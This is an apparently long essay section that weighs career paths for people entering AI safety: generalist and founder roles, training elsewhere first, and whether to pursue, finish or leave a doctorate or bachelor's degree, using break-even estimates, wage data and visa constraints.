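Advisers often suggest non-research work, such as operations or communications, to people who can't get research jobs. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that job ads for generalists also seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A beginner may face fewer qualified rivals than she would in research, but she may not be qualified either.

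She also has fewer places to learn. Aspiring researchers can move through a series of courses and fellowships, while most of the people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* found operations and management staff mainly through personal connections. This has begun to change. In 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field, and Constellation and Kairos created the Generator Residency for generalists.

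Experienced outsiders can have trouble too. One commenter on Nick's post, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, said employers sometimes prefer a candidate with a couple of years in the effective altruism movement to one who has held much more responsibility elsewhere. If so, hiring practices cause part of the shortage of senior staff, and newcomers can't fix that part by studying harder.

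People who found an organization don't need a vacancy, and they can create jobs for others. One respondent to a MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, would not exist without MATS. But investors and incubators, which help new organizations get started, usually want evidence that a founder is credible, which in AI safety often means a research record. Founding is therefore a better option for someone who has finished a good fellowship than for someone who has just been rejected from one.

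For most rejected applicants, a job in a related field is the more realistic alternative. Barnes pointed out that many useful roles are outside the small group of organizations where competition is fiercest. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed recommended startups for learning operations and engineering. They also thought one to three years of general policy work was plenty for someone moving into AI policy. A junior job in a legislator's office could provide that experience, even if it involved no AI at first.

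A long search for a safety job makes it more attractive to train elsewhere first. Suppose a newcomer has five years left in which her work can matter. If a safety organization would hire her today, two years of training elsewhere would have to raise her output by 67 percent to break even. If she would first spend a year on failed applications, the training would have to raise her output by only 33 percent, because she would be giving up four years of safety work instead of five. This assumes that an employer hires her as soon as the training ends, which is more likely if she has gained a skill the field lacks.

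She can keep applying in the meantime without giving up her salary. Pivotal says its main application form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, so she could fill in several such forms over a weekend.

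## Whether to start or finish a degree

Many of the people filling in those forms are students or could return to study, and they have to decide whether a degree is worth the time. Advisers disagree most about the doctorate, which takes three to seven years depending on the country. In the United States, many applications are due around December 15 for a start the following September. A person who applied this month for a five-year program would graduate in 2032.

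### What a doctoral student gains

Supporters and critics agree that a doctorate can build research taste, the ability to come up with ideas and judge which are worth pursuing. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, lists this among the good reasons to do one. A student develops research taste by trying an idea, watching it fail and trying another. A researcher whose boss picks all her problems gets less of this practice.

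A doctoral student may also learn to set her own research agenda. Nanda told Wiblin that AI safety still needs people who can start new lines of research. He thought doctorates were often a better place to learn this than industry, because supervisors are more willing than managers to let people follow their own ideas. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes a similar case. Employers told MATS that they lacked research leads, who often have doctorates, though most people who finish a doctorate don't become research leads.

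Not every student gets this freedom. Professors hire some students for a single grant-funded project, and some professors reject most of their students' ideas. Nanda also warned that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and a good researcher isn't necessarily a patient teacher. Before accepting her place, the graduate with two offers would learn more about how the supervisor treats students from current and former students than from the supervisor's publications.

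A funded doctorate also pays someone to do research for several years. One reply to the essay against doctorates called it the easiest research funding to get for anyone who doesn't already have a PhD, and noted that students can attend fellowships and courses along the way. Taking a doctoral place may add more to the field than taking a job. If the graduate turns down the safety organization, it will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, but if she turns down the doctorate, her place might go to someone with no interest in the subject. The field benefits from this only if she can work on safety during the doctorate, and Lawsen warned in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that she might not be able to.

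The credential itself matters less in machine learning than many students think. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the people who lead the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how AI models reach their answers, have no graduate degrees. Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, joked on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most important reason for his early success was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD." He also said his success was mostly luck, and that he had joined a tiny field just before it grew. A student who skips a doctorate today would enter a much more crowded field.

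### What the years cost

Many academic papers influence nobody. The former doctoral student thinks this is partly because academics are too far from the companies building the most advanced AI. A researcher inside a company hears about safety problems as they arise and can implement a solution herself. Academics have to guess which problems matter, and universities reward them for publications and grants whether or not they guess right. The essay makes an exception for fundamental research, which may not become useful until years later.

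Academics also have limited computing power and usually can't examine the inner workings of companies' most advanced models. When a reader asked how much this mattered, the essay's writer called it a "medium-sized deal." An academic can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like it enough to try it on a large one. Studying how small models work, designing tests and looking for ways to make a model misbehave need less computation. Even so, the writer regularly gave up on ideas for experiments for lack of computing power.

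Lawsen added that this matters most if transformative AI comes soon, because developers would then probably have built it by scaling up something like today's best systems, which academics find hardest to work on. The graduate would have less time to use her doctorate, and she would also have spent it working less closely with the systems that turned out to matter.

Feedback in a doctorate can be slow. A project takes months or years, and a student may meet her supervisor once a week and learn only after finishing whether anyone will publish or use the result. The former student describes people working alone on difficult problems, having papers rejected for poor reasons and losing months of work when someone else published the same result first. They became unhappy and unproductive and saw the same happen to others. They argue that damage to a student's mental health also reduces what she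 can do later. Lawsen thought many people should not do a doctorate, whatever their AI timelines, because the work can be so emotionally hard.

The essay describes one person's experience of a German program, and its writer is less confident that the arguments apply elsewhere. It also compares a doctorate mostly with a job at a leading AI company, which few applicants can get. The graduate's other offer is from a small safety organization, which may have no more access to advanced models than a university and little more computing power.

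Lawsen thought it was usually better to see a doctorate as an entry-level research job than as more years of school. On that view, a graduate is comparing two junior jobs and can ask the same questions about both, such as who would check her work and whether anyone would use it. The comparison works less well while a student is mostly taking classes. It doesn't work for careers that require a doctorate, such as becoming a professor, because someone who skips the doctorate has to choose a different career and can't simply start the same one six years sooner.

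### Leaving is quick but coming back is slow

Nanda thinks people who worry about the length of a doctorate often assume, wrongly, that they have to finish it. He sees a doctorate as a place to learn, so he thinks a student who gets a research job she expects to go better than her doctorate has learned enough and should leave. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing what Nanda considered fantastic interpretability work, to leave his doctorate a few years early and join Google DeepMind. Nanda admitted he was biased because he was the one hiring.

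The option to leave early can shorten the expected delay considerably. If a student has a 30 percent chance of receiving an offer good enough to leave for at the end of each year of a five-year doctorate, she would spend an average of 2.8 years studying. If transformative AI has a median date four years away and she does nothing useful while studying, the break-even boost falls from 138 percent to 56 percent. The 30 percent is an invented figure, and she would still have to improve by 56 percent in the shorter time. Engels got his offer because his research had already impressed the person hiring, so a student whose work nobody in the field sees should expect a lower chance.

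Returning takes longer. If the graduate turned down her place and regretted it in January, she would already have missed most American deadlines. She would have to apply the following December and start about 20 months after changing her mind. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* uses this delay to argue that people without firm plans should apply early. An application costs about $80 in fees and takes a few days to a few weeks of work. Applicants who get an offer can wait until September to decide whether to start. The post's writer applied while very unsure about doing a doctorate, got several good offers and became more enthusiastic over the following year.

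Leaving can be harder than it looks. The former student knows people who should quit but don't, partly because they would feel they were failing or letting others down. Before starting the doctorate, the former student had promised to reconsider it later and be ready to leave, which made leaving easier. Taking a year's leave of absence is easier still, and Nanda said it was often simple to arrange. Leaving may also upset a supervisor, who may then be less willing to accept another safety researcher.

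A student who leaves early also loses some of the degree's benefits. She keeps what she has learned about research but doesn't get the credential, so the option to leave is worth little to someone who wants to be a professor. If she leaves in her second year to work on someone else's agenda, she may also miss the years in which she would have learned to set her own. Nanda says he gives his team some autonomy, but that some industry teams want people who will just do engineering.

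Even though she could leave the doctorate, the graduate would have to turn down a safety job to start it, and she couldn't be sure of getting another one. She could instead take the job and apply for a doctorate in a year or two, with better references and a clearer idea of what she wanted to study. 80,000 Hours' *College advice* notes that people can do something unusual for about two years after college and then use graduate school to return to a standard path. If she changed her mind at the wrong time, she might have to wait 20 months to start, but she would be doing useful work in the meantime.

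For people with no job offer, the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. The essay urging people to apply is mostly for junior researchers who have finished a program such as MATS and have no firm plans. It takes no strong position on whether someone with a competitive alternative should do a doctorate. The essay against doctorates recommends trying for jobs and fellowships first, but considers a doctorate reasonable for those who have tried and failed. It says many programs below the very top are easier to get into than safety organizations. That may be optimistic, since the other essay calls machine learning programs very competitive, and a commenter put acceptance at several British doctoral centers at about 10 percent. MATS makes offers to a smaller share of its applicants, although it attracts different people.

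### Undergraduates who left over AI

Some undergraduates have dropped out because they thought AI would leave them no time to use a degree. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, told *Forbes* she was concerned she might not be alive to graduate. She became a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return, according to *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore's summary of the *Forbes* report.

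Few students seem to have done the same. *College life with short AGI timelines*, an essay by a recent Harvard graduate, estimates that around 10 students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, and predicts that many more will. More than 100 students there were considering careers in AI safety, so most of those who took the risk seriously had stayed. The estimate is informal, and a student can't use it to predict how leaving would turn out for her.

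University dropout figures don't measure how many students leave because of AI, since they include people who leave for any reason. Chan (2026) reports in *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford* that 2.54 percent of Stanford's first-year undergraduates did not return for a second year. One student she interviewed plans to take leave to run a company that digitizes hospital records in East Africa. Another, David Pantera, left a master's in business after a year and now builds AI models at Google DeepMind. He suggests that students list what they want from university and consider leaving once they have it, unless the list includes the degree itself. He thinks the degree should be on the list more often for undergraduates, because employers are more likely to require a bachelor's degree than a master's.

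When friends asked the Harvard graduate whether they should leave, the graduate asked, "Drop out to do what?" A full-time job in AI safety was a good answer. Studying alone and looking for work was a poor one, because a student can do both while enrolled, without a gap on her résumé. Blair's case partly fits this advice, because she now does direct work. Her fear of dying before graduation made the degree less valuable to her, but it was not a sufficient reason to leave, because she still needed something better to do with the time.

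In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student in Atlanta who had finished one year of college was considering leaving in 2026 without a specific job in mind. The student wanted to do general work such as organizing, and thought that studying took time from AI safety projects and kept them away from Berkeley and Washington, where much of the field is. But they worried that they had not yet learned enough to contribute in the long run. They described their belief in short timelines as "pretty unprincipled" and planned to decide by 2027.

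The student's most useful point was that people can stay enrolled without studying full-time. They estimated that their engagement with school had fallen from about 65 percent of the maximum to 40 percent in the first year, and would be nearer 15 percent if they took only one class. Leaving would free much less time for them than for someone with a full timetable. Someone replied suggesting an easier major that might take 15 hours a week, which would leave time for other work and keep the degree as insurance in case AI took longer than expected.

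The Harvard graduate similarly designed their own major to avoid time-consuming requirements, and estimates that this gave them hundreds of extra hours for AI safety research. They now think they went slightly too far, because their current work needs more statistics than they learned. 80,000 Hours also recommends a light course load, because extra courses take time from internships, side projects and meeting people, and add little to the degree's value as a credential. It advises students who find something that looks better than a degree to do it on the side, leave the degree if it goes well, and keep the option to return.

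### What a bachelor's degree is worth

The College Board's *Education Pays 2026* reports that in the United States in 2024, median pay for full-time workers aged 25 and over whose highest degree was a bachelor's was 62 percent above that of high school graduates, or 56 percent after tax. College doesn't cause all of this gap, because people who go to college would often have earned more anyway. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated that adjusting for intelligence and family background removes between one-fifth and two-fifths of the premium, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Jobs. That would reduce the 62 percent gap to roughly 37 to 50 percent.

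Even when a degree raises pay substantially, it takes time to recover its cost. 80,000 Hours' *Should you do a degree?* (2014) concluded that a degree was normally the best choice for people who could get one. It estimated the return at about 10 percent a year, so a degree costing £100,000 in fees and lost earnings would add about £10,000 a year to later pay. At that rate, a graduate has to work for ten years to recover the cost. If AI made her qualifications irrelevant five years after she graduated, she would recover only half.

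The calculation is very different for a student who has almost finished. Suppose the £100,000 is spread evenly over four years and employers pay extra only for a completed degree. A student with one year left would spend another £25,000 and recover it in two and a half years of work, while a student with three years left would need seven and a half years. The same forecast could therefore be a good reason for a first-year student to leave for a safety job but a poor reason for a final-year student to do so. Pay is only a rough guide to how much good either student could do.

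AI may already be reducing the value of a degree. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) finds that the pay advantage of US graduates fell between 2022 and 2026, and links about 28 percent of the fall to slower wage growth in jobs exposed to AI, which employ many graduates. The paper describes this link only as a correlation. The New York Fed's *College labor market* page put unemployment among recent graduates at about 5.7 percent in early 2026, and reported that 41.5 percent of those with jobs did work that doesn't normally require a degree.

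These figures are discouraging for students, but they don't show that leaving would be better. Someone who drops out has to compete with underemployed graduates for many of the same jobs. A degree could even become more useful in hiring if employers stop trusting work samples.

A reply on *less wronger numb89's Shortform* suggests basing the decision on the plausible futures in which it matters most. Someone who expects civilization to collapse in two or three years loses little by skipping university, but probably gains little either. If transformative AI is decades away, the degree could affect her whole career. This advice is sensible for a student with no good alternative, but less so for one who already has a job offer in AI safety, since her work in the next three years could matter most if AI arrives early.

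### Research, government and the right to work

In technical research, what someone has built or discovered can make up for a missing degree. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who didn't attend college. Someone with a strong offer in research engineering therefore has little reason to do a doctorate first. A doctorate makes more sense for someone who wants to lead research and has found a supervisor who will let them pursue their own ideas.

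*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that government agencies care about credentials much more than small startups do, and that larger organizations may rely on a doctorate because they can't judge technical ability themselves. An undergraduate who hopes to work in government therefore has a stronger reason to finish her degree than one who wants to be an engineer. A doctorate would add credibility in AI policy too, but someone who spent six years on one before doing any policy work could miss the most important decisions. Some AI policy questions are so new that she could read nearly everything written on them in a few months. She also can't count on a credential to get her in, as the Canadian philosophy graduate found after a master's degree and a government internship.

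For people who need a visa, a degree may be the only practical way to stay near the work. The Harvard graduate thinks they would probably have left by their third year, but as an international student they needed a bachelor's degree to remain in the United States. One commenter on the essay urging people to apply called American higher education one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the country, particularly for people who are junior or have an unusual work history. A funded doctorate also costs the student far less than most other routes.

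The same students have less freedom to leave. If a doctoral student's right to live in a country depends on being enrolled, she can't accept a better job until the employer has arranged another visa, and a leave of absence might require her to go home. She should find out how long a new visa would take before she enrolls, because being able to leave early is much less useful if an employer can't wait.
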